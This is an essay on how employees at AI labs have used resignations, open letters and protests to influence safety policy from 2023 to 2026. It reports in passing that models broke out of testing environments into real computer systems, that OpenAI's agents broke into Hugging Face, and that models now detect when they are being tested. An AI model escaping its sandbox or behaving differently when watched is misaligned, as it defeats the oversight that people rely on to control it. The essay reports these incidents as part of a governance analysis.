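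The choice of new directors fits this second account. Nadella testified that he had proposed mostly general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing OpenAI for more advanced AI, told the court that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience. She left after the company broke up her team in 2024, and many of its safety researchers left that year. But Taylor pointed out that the outgoing directors had technically appointed their successors, so they had some say. They kept D'Angelo on the board and kept Altman off it for four months.

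It is less clear that the directors dismissed Altman over safety. Shear said there had been no specific disagreement about it, and a person familiar with the matter told Albergotti that neither the risks of the technology nor the pace of progress was the reason. But the complaint about Altman's honesty still bore on safety, because a board can't oversee safety if it can't rely on what the chief executive tells it.

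The evidence for that complaint has grown since 2023. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports testimony in which Murati described Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person". According to The New Yorker's investigation, as summarised in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), memos by Sutskever and Dario Amodei contained "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". None of the three is a neutral witness, since Sutskever and Amodei went on to run competitors and Murati founded one. Musk runs another, and his lawyers chose many of the documents now public. The jury sided with OpenAI and Altman in May 2026, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The jurors were deciding Musk's claims about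 the charity and did not rule on whether the board had been right to dismiss Altman.

The two accounts are more compatible than their supporters suggest. The directors probably had serious grounds for distrusting Altman, but they handled his dismissal so badly that they lost the support of almost all their employees. The signatures of 97 percent of employees are strong evidence of that mishandling but very weak evidence that the distrust was unfounded, because hardly any of the signers had seen the memo. If the directors had published its main claims on the Friday, more employees might have hesitated, although the share sale would still have been a reason to sign.

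## What do resignations over safety achieve?

OpenAI's staff got their chief executive back in 2023 partly because they could still threaten to leave. A researcher who has resigned over safety can no longer make that threat, and her employer can often replace her. Any effect she has will come mainly through other people, such as former colleagues, possible recruits, the public and regulators.

### OpenAI's promise to the Superalignment team

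In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20 percent of the computing power the company already had in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). The pledge didn't cover later additions, so if OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold over the four years, the promised amount would be only 2 percent of the total.

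Both leaders, Sutskever and Leike, left OpenAI in the same week of May 2024, but only Leike protested. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AI that was safe and beneficial. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He also wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute". Sam Altman agreed that OpenAI had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

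OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Later that month Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to getting the fifth of computing power it had been promised and that managers had repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Lawfare concluded that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. Even if safety researchers do more good inside the teams that build its models, as OpenAI could argue, that would not explain why it had refused them chips before.

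In July 2024 five senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Altman then wrote that the company would give at least 20 percent of its computing resources to "safety efforts across the entire company". That promise is much easier to keep than the original pledge, because those efforts can include teaching a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests, which OpenAI has to do anyway to sell its products.

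OpenAI's board also set up a safety committee two weeks after Leike resigned. His criticism may well have contributed to that decision, but the company was also facing anger over its exit agreements at the time and had just begun training a new model. Altman sat on the committee at first but left in September, when it became an independent body that could delay releases.

More safety staff left over the summer. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that OpenAI once had about 30 people working on the long-term dangers of AI and that about 16 remained by August. He told Fortune (2024) that people who wanted to publish research about these dangers faced a "chilling effect" and that the company's communications and lobbying staff were gaining influence. He could not say why each of the others had left.

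Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on preparing for artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work), resigned in October after six years. The company disbanded his team, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*. Brundage did not think OpenAI was ready for the technology it was trying to build, and he expected to be more effective outside the company. OpenAI said it supported his decision to do policy research elsewhere.

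### The resignations of February 2026

On February 9, 2026, Mrinank Sharma told his colleagues at Anthropic that he was leaving. He had led the company's Safeguards Research Team since its creation a year earlier. In his letter, he warned that the world was "in peril", but Landymore called the letter "painfully devoid of specifics". Sharma mentioned pressure at Anthropic to set aside what really matters, but also worried about biological weapons and other global crises, according to Heise's *AI security expert resigns from Anthropic, says the world is in danger*. He planned to devote himself to poetry.

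Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for Sharma's work and pointed out that he had not been its head of safety. Sharma had not asked for any specific change, so the company would have struggled to do what he wanted even if it had been willing. Later that month, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train more capable models without guaranteed safeguards.

Zoë Hitzig's objection was much more specific. She resigned from OpenAI the same week because it had begun testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit", as longform.social (2026) reported. She feared the company would use what people had told the chatbot to manipulate them. OpenAI had said that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it went ahead with the test.

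### Jacob Coxon

Jacob Coxon announced on September 8, 2026, that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) quotes him as writing, "Neither company is acting responsibly." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had grasped it but were racing anyway because they trusted no rival to be as careful.

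Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. He predicted that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners, and he was alarmed that models now detect when researchers are testing them. His resignation is therefore evidence of what a well-placed employee feared, but not of misconduct.

Three colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and said the company did not yet have a plan for making superintelligent systems safe. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

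Anthropic doesn't seem to have replied to Coxon directly. Within a week, however, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and warned that swarms of rogue AI agents might seize control of the internet within six months, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO calls for slowdown of AI development amid safety concerns*. Altman backed the idea of a slowdown.

Coxon probably affected the timing of Amodei's appeal more than its content. That summer, models at both companies had broken out of their testing environments and into real computer systems, and more than 1,300 employees across the labs had signed a letter asking for ways to slow development. Two days before Coxon's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had also said he favoured voluntary steps and binding rules to slow the pace. Calling for a slowdown is easier than carrying one out. Nolan reports that on August 28 OpenAI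 had begun training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one.

### David Robinson

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI on October 3, 2026, in an essay for The Atlantic. He had worked there for three and a half years and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He had also led the drafting of the company's current Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks.

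Robinson mainly criticized OpenAI's habit of releasing a product and then finding and fixing its problems. He argued that this approach guarantees occasional failures, which get bigger as models become more capable. His example was the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He wanted labs to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with several layers of protection so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), which relies on TechCrunch's account of the essay.

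OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. It also promised stronger security in its testing environments, more work with outside evaluators and better live monitoring. The first claim has some support, since OpenAI had cancelled the launch of a new version of its Astra model that same week after the model failed the company's own safety tests (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). But the Hugging Face break-in happened during testing, so a careful launch decision would not have prevented it.

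OpenAI made the cancellation before the essay appeared, and most of the measures it listed were responses to the summer's incidents, so Robinson can't take much credit for either. As of early December 2026, his seems to be the most recent prominent resignation over safety.

### Which departures are protests?

Commentators often count any safety researcher's departure as a protest. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* (2025) includes John Schulman and Lilian Weng in an "exodus" from OpenAI, although neither criticised the company when they left. KFGO, an American radio station, reported "alarm bells" from three OpenAI employees in one week of February 2026. Of the three, only Hitzig had resigned in protest. Another had lost her job, and the third was an engineer who had posted about his fears.

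| Person | What happened | What is known about the reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| John Schulman | Left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 | Wanted to do more hands-on safety research, and said OpenAI's leaders had supported such work |
| Lilian Weng | Left OpenAI in November 2024 and joined Thinking Machines | Said she was ready for something new |
| Joaquin Quiñonero Candela | Gave up his post as OpenAI's head of preparedness in 2025 | Moved to another job at OpenAI |
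| A safety executive at OpenAI | Lost her job in early 2026 after opposing the release of AI erotica | OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" |
| Johannes Heidecke | Left as OpenAI's head of safety systems in July 2026 | Has given no public reason |

Heidecke left after OpenAI merged its safety and research organisations and put Mia Glaese in charge of both. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the company was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He said the merger would give safety staff an earlier say in launch decisions. Heidecke may have disagreed, or he may simply not have wanted to work under someone else after running the safety teams himself. His public statements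 don't make the reason clear.

Researchers who resign and clearly warn about AI are not always criticizing their employer. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about AI's dangers, but he said that Google had acted responsibly. Alex Turner, by contrast, left DeepMind in June 2026 to protest its Pentagon deal.

### What the public and politicians did

Resignations can attract attention. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Coxon's post had more than 100 million views within days, compared with 6.1 million for Leike's and about 1 million for Sharma's. In their Center for AI Safety newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported that public interest in AI risk surged after the post, helped by the chief executives' calls for a slowdown.

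However, hearing a view is different from hearing from a person who holds it, especially one who has changed their mind. Lichtenberg thinks Coxon benefited from timing, because Americans had turned against data centres earlier in the year and were more receptive to bad news about AI. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. This can happen whether or not the claim is true, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't make him more credible than Leike or Hinton.

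Most of Coxon's readers also learned little that they could check. Many researchers had been worried about AI for years. In a 2022 survey cited by Nolan, the typical machine-learning researcher estimated a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. Readers did learn that employees of a leading lab were willing to express this worry under their own names.

Leike and Kokotajlo had smaller audiences but drew attention to specific things OpenAI had done, and the company responded to both. It restated its computing pledge in a weaker form and dropped its threat to cancel leavers' equity. Hitzig was just as specific, but OpenAI kept the advertisements. The advertisements could bring in a great deal of money, whereas enforcing the exit terms would have brought in almost none and made recruitment harder. A specific complaint probably works best when the company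 can fix the problem cheaply.

Politicians responded to Coxon quickly. Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell", and a former Treasury minister in Britain had called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*). He introduced it with Representative Greg Casar later that month, but he had already been working on it. Reason reported in November that the bill had not become law.

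The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's resignation with bringing Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune together behind a bill that would let regulators block dangerous models. The article doesn't name the bill, and Cruz had spent much of the previous year trying to stop states from regulating AI, so the claim needs better evidence.

Departures seem to have had more influence on whistleblower law. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to OpenAI in August 2024 about its agreements with staff, which Kokotajlo and others had made public. Nine months later, he introduced a whistleblower bill, which is still not law.

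### What recruits, investors and colleagues did

There is little sign that resignations over safety make it harder for a lab to hire. In 2025, the year after many of its safety staff left, OpenAI hired far more researchers and engineers than it lost, by Zeki's count. Anthropic kept recruiting prominent people after Sharma's letter. The totals could hide a shortage of safety specialists, who are a small part of each lab's staff and probably care most about such warnings, but nobody has published separate figures for them.

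Coxon's warning did not put investors off either. Anthropic's shares opened about a third above the offer price when they began trading ten weeks later. Some commentators had thought the warning might complicate the stock market listing, according to SiliconANGLE.

There is better evidence that resignations influence colleagues, but it comes from a few people. Rosie Campbell, who had worked with Brundage at OpenAI, gave his departure and the closure of their team as reasons for leaving soon afterwards, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. She also mentioned "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture" in her farewell message, Futurism reported. She might have left over the closure alone. Coxon urged other researchers to use the moment to "call for different conditions", and some did so publicly, but there are no reports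 of a wave of resignations at Anthropic.

### Should worried researchers leave or stay?

The best argument for resigning is that people more readily believe a warning from someone who gave something up to issue it. Suppose observers think a researcher is equally likely to be sincere or seeking attention. If 30 percent of sincere researchers would give up a valuable job to issue the warning, but only 3 percent of attention-seekers would, then observers who see him resign should consider him ten times as likely to be sincere as to be seeking attention. They would still have to judge whether his warning is correct.

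Coxon gave up equity by leaving Anthropic two months before any of it vested. If it vested evenly over four years, staying those two months would have brought him an eighth of the grant. But he kept his equity in OpenAI, whereas Kokotajlo had been willing to lose most of his family's wealth. Outsiders usually can't see what a leaver has given up, and some suspect that it is very little. 爱范儿's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article on Robinson, quotes readers who wanted everyone who quits an AI company for reasons of conscience to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That seems reasonable, although a rich person's warning can still be correct.

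People who leave also argue that they can do more from outside. Robinson admitted that perhaps he should have stayed and fought for bigger changes, but said he and his colleagues were too busy "sprinting" to consider them. He concluded that much of the pressure for safety would have to come from outside the company. Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson, wrote that people should take notice when someone so pragmatic decides a problem is too deep to solve from the inside.

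Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, made a strong case for staying in a 2025 essay, *Ten people on the inside*. He argued that even at a lab that is in a hurry and doesn't much care about the danger, about ten worried employees could put in place some precautions that need few resources, such as monitoring what the company's own AI systems do. If all ten resign, the lab will probably carry on without the precautions. This is Hirschman's worry that exit weakens voice, and Kokotajlo's account of OpenAI in 2024 fits it, since those who remained apparently found it harder to publish research on AI's dangers.

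Robinson's experience partly counters Shlegeris's argument. He was a senior member of the safety team and had led the writing of its main policy, but still felt he could not change how OpenAI worked. However, he wanted a different culture, which is far more than Shlegeris expects ten people to achieve, and a monitoring system can be useful even at a company with a bad culture.

The more serious objection to staying is that employees help the company build what they fear and make it look responsible. Hubinger agreed that his employer's technology could kill everyone, which the writer Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found more shocking than Coxon's resignation. Hubinger could reply that rivals would build the technology anyway and that his research makes a disaster less likely. Both claims may be true, but nearly everyone at a lab can say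 the same about their own work, and most of them would lose a lot of money if they concluded otherwise.

What a resignation achieves depends partly on the person's job. When someone like Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, leaves and his warning has no effect, he has at worst slowed the lab very slightly. When a safety researcher leaves, the lab may lose work that nobody else there will do, so her warning has to achieve more to make up for it. She can avoid some of this loss by continuing the work elsewhere, as Leike did at Anthropic.

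Employees who stay and dissent publicly can also make someone who leaves more credible. Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only four months, and the company might have argued that he barely knew it. That became much harder once Hubinger, Marks and Benton backed him, because they still worked there and could speak with authority. They also risked being fired, which Coxon no longer did.

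## What have employees won by protesting without leaving?

Most employees who object to what their lab is doing keep their jobs and protest by signing open letters, arguing with managers and criticising the company online.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI dropped its threat to cancel departing employees' equity, 13 people published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind. None was a senior executive. Only five still worked at either lab, and the four at OpenAI withheld their names.

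They wanted AI companies to encourage open debate, stop using contracts to prevent criticism about risk, and set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and independent experts. They also wanted protection for employees who published confidential information about risks after every other channel had failed.

OpenAI replied that it valued debate, was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. It had released most former employees from their non-disparagement terms before the letter appeared, so the letter did not prompt that. In October 2024 it published its internal policy on raising concerns, and since January 2026 California has required the largest developers to provide an anonymous channel. No frontier lab seems to have accepted the demand that employees be allowed to judge for themselves when to reveal confidential information.

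### Military contracts

Google's staff won a clear victory over military work in 2018. About 4,000 employees (roughly 5 percent of the workforce) signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but dropped that promise in February 2025. In May 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed an internal letter asking the company to end its military contracts. Three months later, Time reported that they had received no meaningful response.

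The next big dispute began early in 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", asking their own leaders to refuse the same demands. By February 27, the Pentagon's deadline, more than 300 people at Google and more than 60 at OpenAI had signed, some anonymously.

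Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's limits. That night he announced that OpenAI had agreed to supply models for the Pentagon's classified network, and said the agreement respected those limits. Critics doubted that its wording would enforce them. A few days later he admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added explicit language against the surveillance of Americans. The companies did not hold out together as the signatories had wanted, though the signatories' objections may have improved the contract. Customers were also deleting ChatGPT and downloading Claude that weekend, which probably worried OpenAI's managers at least as much as the objections did.

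Google's staff won less, since the company later made its own deal with the Pentagon for classified work.

Employees were in a weaker position in 2026 than in 2018. Maven was worth little to Google, and about one employee in twenty had signed the letter against it. By 2026 the government was a more important customer, and a lab that refused a contract could expect a rival to take it. The 300 Google employees who signed in 2026 were also well under 1 percent of its workforce, although the organisers had only a few days to collect signatures.

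### Unions

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that about 300 of DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union. They objected to Google's decision to drop its weapons promise and to its reported sales to Israel's military. British law can oblige an employer to negotiate with a union that has majority support, but only over pay, hours and holidays, so even a recognised union would have no legal right to bargain over DeepMind's customers. The union drive did not stop Google from later making a deal with the Pentagon.

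In the United States, some Google employees formed the Alphabet Workers Union in 2021, but it represents a small minority and cannot bargain for the whole workforce. OpenAI has no recognised union. In May 2023, about 150 people who had labelled or moderated content for ChatGPT, TikTok and Facebook voted in Nairobi to form a union. They had worked for contractors, and some of those who worked on ChatGPT had earned less than $2 an hour.

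Leading researchers have little need for a union to raise their pay, since an offer from a rival lab does so faster. A union could help them more with dismissals, by insisting that the company explain its reasons and hear the employee's side before dismissing them.

### Pacing the Frontier

The largest campaign to unite staff from several labs began on July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. In a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", employees warned that AI companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the American government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of automated AI development. They did not ask any lab to slow down yet.

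No lab wants to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compares the labs' position to the prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down, but any lab that does so alone falls behind. A lab would risk less by slowing down if it could check that its rivals had slowed too. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that some experts envision something like nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and can verify the other's compliance.

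The open letter had 1,134 signatures on its first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It had 1,224 a day later, according to Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by August 2, according to Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*. Mowshowitz also reproduces a count by the researcher Andrew Trask, who compared the signatures on the first evening with each company's number of employees on LinkedIn.

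| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

LinkedIn counts may overstate OpenAI's staff, because people can be slow to update their profiles after leaving. Press reports in March put its workforce at about 4,500, which would mean nearly 8 percent had signed. By either measure, the share was far below the 97 percent who signed the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return.

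However, the signatories were unusually senior. They included Dario Amodei and his Anthropic co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Jakub Pachocki and Mark Chen, who lead OpenAI's research, signed too, as did Shengjia Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, and Anca Dragan, who leads safety work at DeepMind. John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence also signed. Mowshowitz pointed out that xAI was missing.

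OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the American government, and Anthropic pointed out that it had reached a similar conclusion in its own research the month before.

The Next Web collected several objections from critics. The economist Christian Catalini asked why China would wait if American labs slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote that the companies' leaders "could just stop". Others suspected established labs of wanting rules that would keep new competitors out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, complained instead that the statement played down the danger.

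The cautious wording that Soares disliked probably explains much of the support. Someone who thought it was too early to slow down could still sign, because the statement only asked for the means to slow down later. But this makes the signatures harder to interpret, since some signers wanted a slowdown soon and others hoped never to need one.

### When the chief executive signs too

A staff petition is usually evidence of employee power when managers concede something they had opposed. On June 4, almost eight weeks before the petition, Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development. Its managers had nothing to concede because its employees were asking Washington for much the same thing as the company.

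OpenAI's endorsement of the petition is harder to count as a win for employees. Altman told reporters the day after the launch that his company had helped to shape the petition's language, and that he had discussed the need to pace development with White House officials. A company that endorses a petition it helped to word has not yielded to its staff. OpenAI also gave up very little, because the petition was addressed to the government and did not require the company to change what it was building.

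Employees may have influenced OpenAI's position before anyone drafted the petition. Jasmine Wang, who managed safety projects at OpenAI, coined the term "pacing" in its current sense, according to a later letter by her and two colleagues. If so, an employee well below the top of the company supplied an idea that Altman, its chief executive, then took to Washington. That would be influence by persuasion, which does not show that staff could have forced him to adopt an idea he disliked. The Hugging Face break-in explains his change of tone at least as well. He said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training.

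Meta is a better test because its chief executive disagreed. On the day Zhao, Meta's chief scientist, signed, Mark Zuckerberg said that rival labs' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and that tightly controlling the technology would mean abandoning the company's values. There is no sign that Zhao's signature changed Zuckerberg's mind.

Governments have not yet given the signatories what they asked for, and Congress has passed no law on pacing. In late September 2026, executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House, which Donald Trump called "morally binding" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026)). The companies promised to regulate themselves but did not set up an international system for checking one another. The same week, the Washington Post reported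 that the Federal Trade Commission had opened a broad investigation into safety practices at Anthropic and OpenAI.

American officials had already shown that they could slow individual companies. Nolan reports that in the two months before the petition, export controls forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another. The officials had few published rules, and the labs lacked a predictable system that would apply to all of them at once, including those in China.

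### Have researchers changed company policy?

In October 2026 Curi reported that a small group of elite researchers was shaping policy at OpenAI and other labs. In her most specific example, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to Leading the Future, a pro-AI political group that had campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI. Some researchers had openly criticised the group.

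Employees also told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers in several states. The company had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a bill in California that would require independent audits.

An OpenAI spokesperson gave a different explanation, saying that the company had a lot of internal debate but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it saw in its technology and how quickly it was advancing. This plausibly explains why a company might start to support audits, but not why its president would cancel a political donation. The cancellation seems more likely to have been a response to critics inside or outside the company.

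By then there were many more outside critics. People close to the companies told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash and to closer scrutiny after the summer's safety incidents. Some regulation looked inevitable, and the executives preferred to help write it. Brockman cancelled his donation about five weeks before the midterm elections, when money from an AI executive might have embarrassed the candidates it was meant to help.

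These causes are hard to separate because the incidents that alarmed researchers also alarmed voters and executives. Employees also have an interest in overstating their influence, and companies have an interest in denying it, since admitting that they gave in to staff would invite more demands. The most useful evidence may come from an OpenAI investor, who told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. An investor has less reason than a researcher to exaggerate researchers' power, but this was one person's opinion about the industry, not an account of a particular decision.

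Some officials in Washington believed the staff had influence and disliked it. A source close to the administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy. A White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner.

Curi also reports that after Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, researchers complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal. She gives no details, and Anthropic's leaders had publicly taken the same position as their staff, so the researchers may not have prevented any concession Amodei wanted to make.

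Even so, employees' views could have affected Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that negotiators can gain from being unable to give way. If the Pentagon believed that Anthropic's best researchers would leave over a weaker contract, it had less reason to keep asking for one. But the same constraint can prevent any agreement, and Anthropic did lose government business.

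### The dismissals of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, the day before Curi's article appeared, OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed Jasmine Wang and the safety researchers Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three had been outspoken. On September 10, Balesni posted that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

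OpenAI said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Its investigation found a pattern of misconduct, according to *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (CBS News, 2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation (cited in Sinkewicz, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, 2026). OpenAI has not published the details. On October 9 it said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

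The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and in posts on X. Their explanations differ considerably:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, which OpenAI had asked to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He says OpenAI told him, but did not put in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
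- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models "monitorable", which means that people can still follow a model's written reasoning and spot signs of trouble. He says he discussed this work with directors and senior executives, and took sensitive details out of documents before sharing them.
- Wang says OpenAI objected to her having read an executive's email. The company had given her access to the account for recruiting, and she says she had asked for its removal, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes.

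They also denied having told The Information that OpenAI's new Astra model might be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers, argued in the commentary *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals exposed the risks of letting AI companies regulate themselves.

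Outsiders can't settle who is right. OpenAI has good reason to control who receives its secrets, and it may have evidence it cannot publish for legal reasons. Hundreds of its employees had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and nobody has reported that it dismissed any of them for signing. But Korbak and colleagues say the company was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation while they worked on it. If so, conduct that seemed normal in August could have become grounds for dismissal by October.

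OpenAI had let the three say alarming things in public for weeks, and it says it dismissed them over their handling of information, not their opinions. That distinction is awkward for safety staff, because outside evaluators need inside information to check a company's claims. Balesni's work could also have hurt OpenAI's business more than any post on X, since a commitment between labs might have stopped it from using some profitable model designs. Whistleblower law probably wouldn't help much, because METR is neither a regulator nor part of the company.

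In April 2024 OpenAI fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner had earlier sent the board a memo saying the company's security was too weak to stop foreign spies, and says he received an official warning for it, according to the commentary *OpenAI 8 the right to warn*. He also says the company questioned him about his team's loyalty before firing him. OpenAI denied that it fired him over his security concerns.

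In their letter, Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep its models monitorable, to reaffirm that staff could raise concerns, and to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR or give outside auditors much less access.

OpenAI did keep METR. On November 16 it announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would assess its models from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also set out protocols for things such as discussions with employees, disputes and publication, which may meet part of the request for clearer rules.

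The fear about access was better founded. On September 12 Altman had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but falls short of Altman's promise. He also notes that Altman was responding to a similar promise from Anthropic, so competition between the labs may have influenced him more than staff pressure did.

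Wang had urged her former colleagues to take a stand. The letter ended with a slogan OpenAI's staff had posted during the 2023 crisis, that the company "is nothing without its people". But in 2023 most senior managers had wanted the same outcome as the staff, and Microsoft had offered everyone a job. This time management had made the decision the three were protesting against, and there are no reports of a mass threat to quit.

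Wang said the message to remaining staff was that raising concerns or working closely with outside safety groups could get them fired. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes continuing controversy among OpenAI's staff a week later, so the dismissals had not silenced everyone. Their long-term effect will be hard to measure, because an employee who decides not to send METR a worrying test result leaves no record of that decision.

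## When does the power to quit outweigh legal control, and will it last?

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but they gave way within five days. Its managers apparently had the legal right to dismiss three safety researchers in 2026, and they did not give way. Economists and sociologists had worked out much of the explanation for this difference long before either event, mostly by studying companies and crowds unrelated to AI.

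### The right to decide and control over decisions

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In its model, a boss and a subordinate each try to find out which of several projects is best. If the boss finds out, she chooses. If only the subordinate does, she accepts his proposal, because his aims partly match hers and choosing without that information could turn out much worse. He then has real authority, although she could still overrule him.

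Suppose a lab's directors understand 10 percent of technical decisions well enough to choose for themselves, and its researchers understand 80 percent. The directors then settle 10 percent of the decisions, the researchers settle 72 percent (80 percent of the remaining 90), and nobody knows enough to settle the other 18 percent. The researchers' share grows when directors have too much to oversee or must decide in a hurry.

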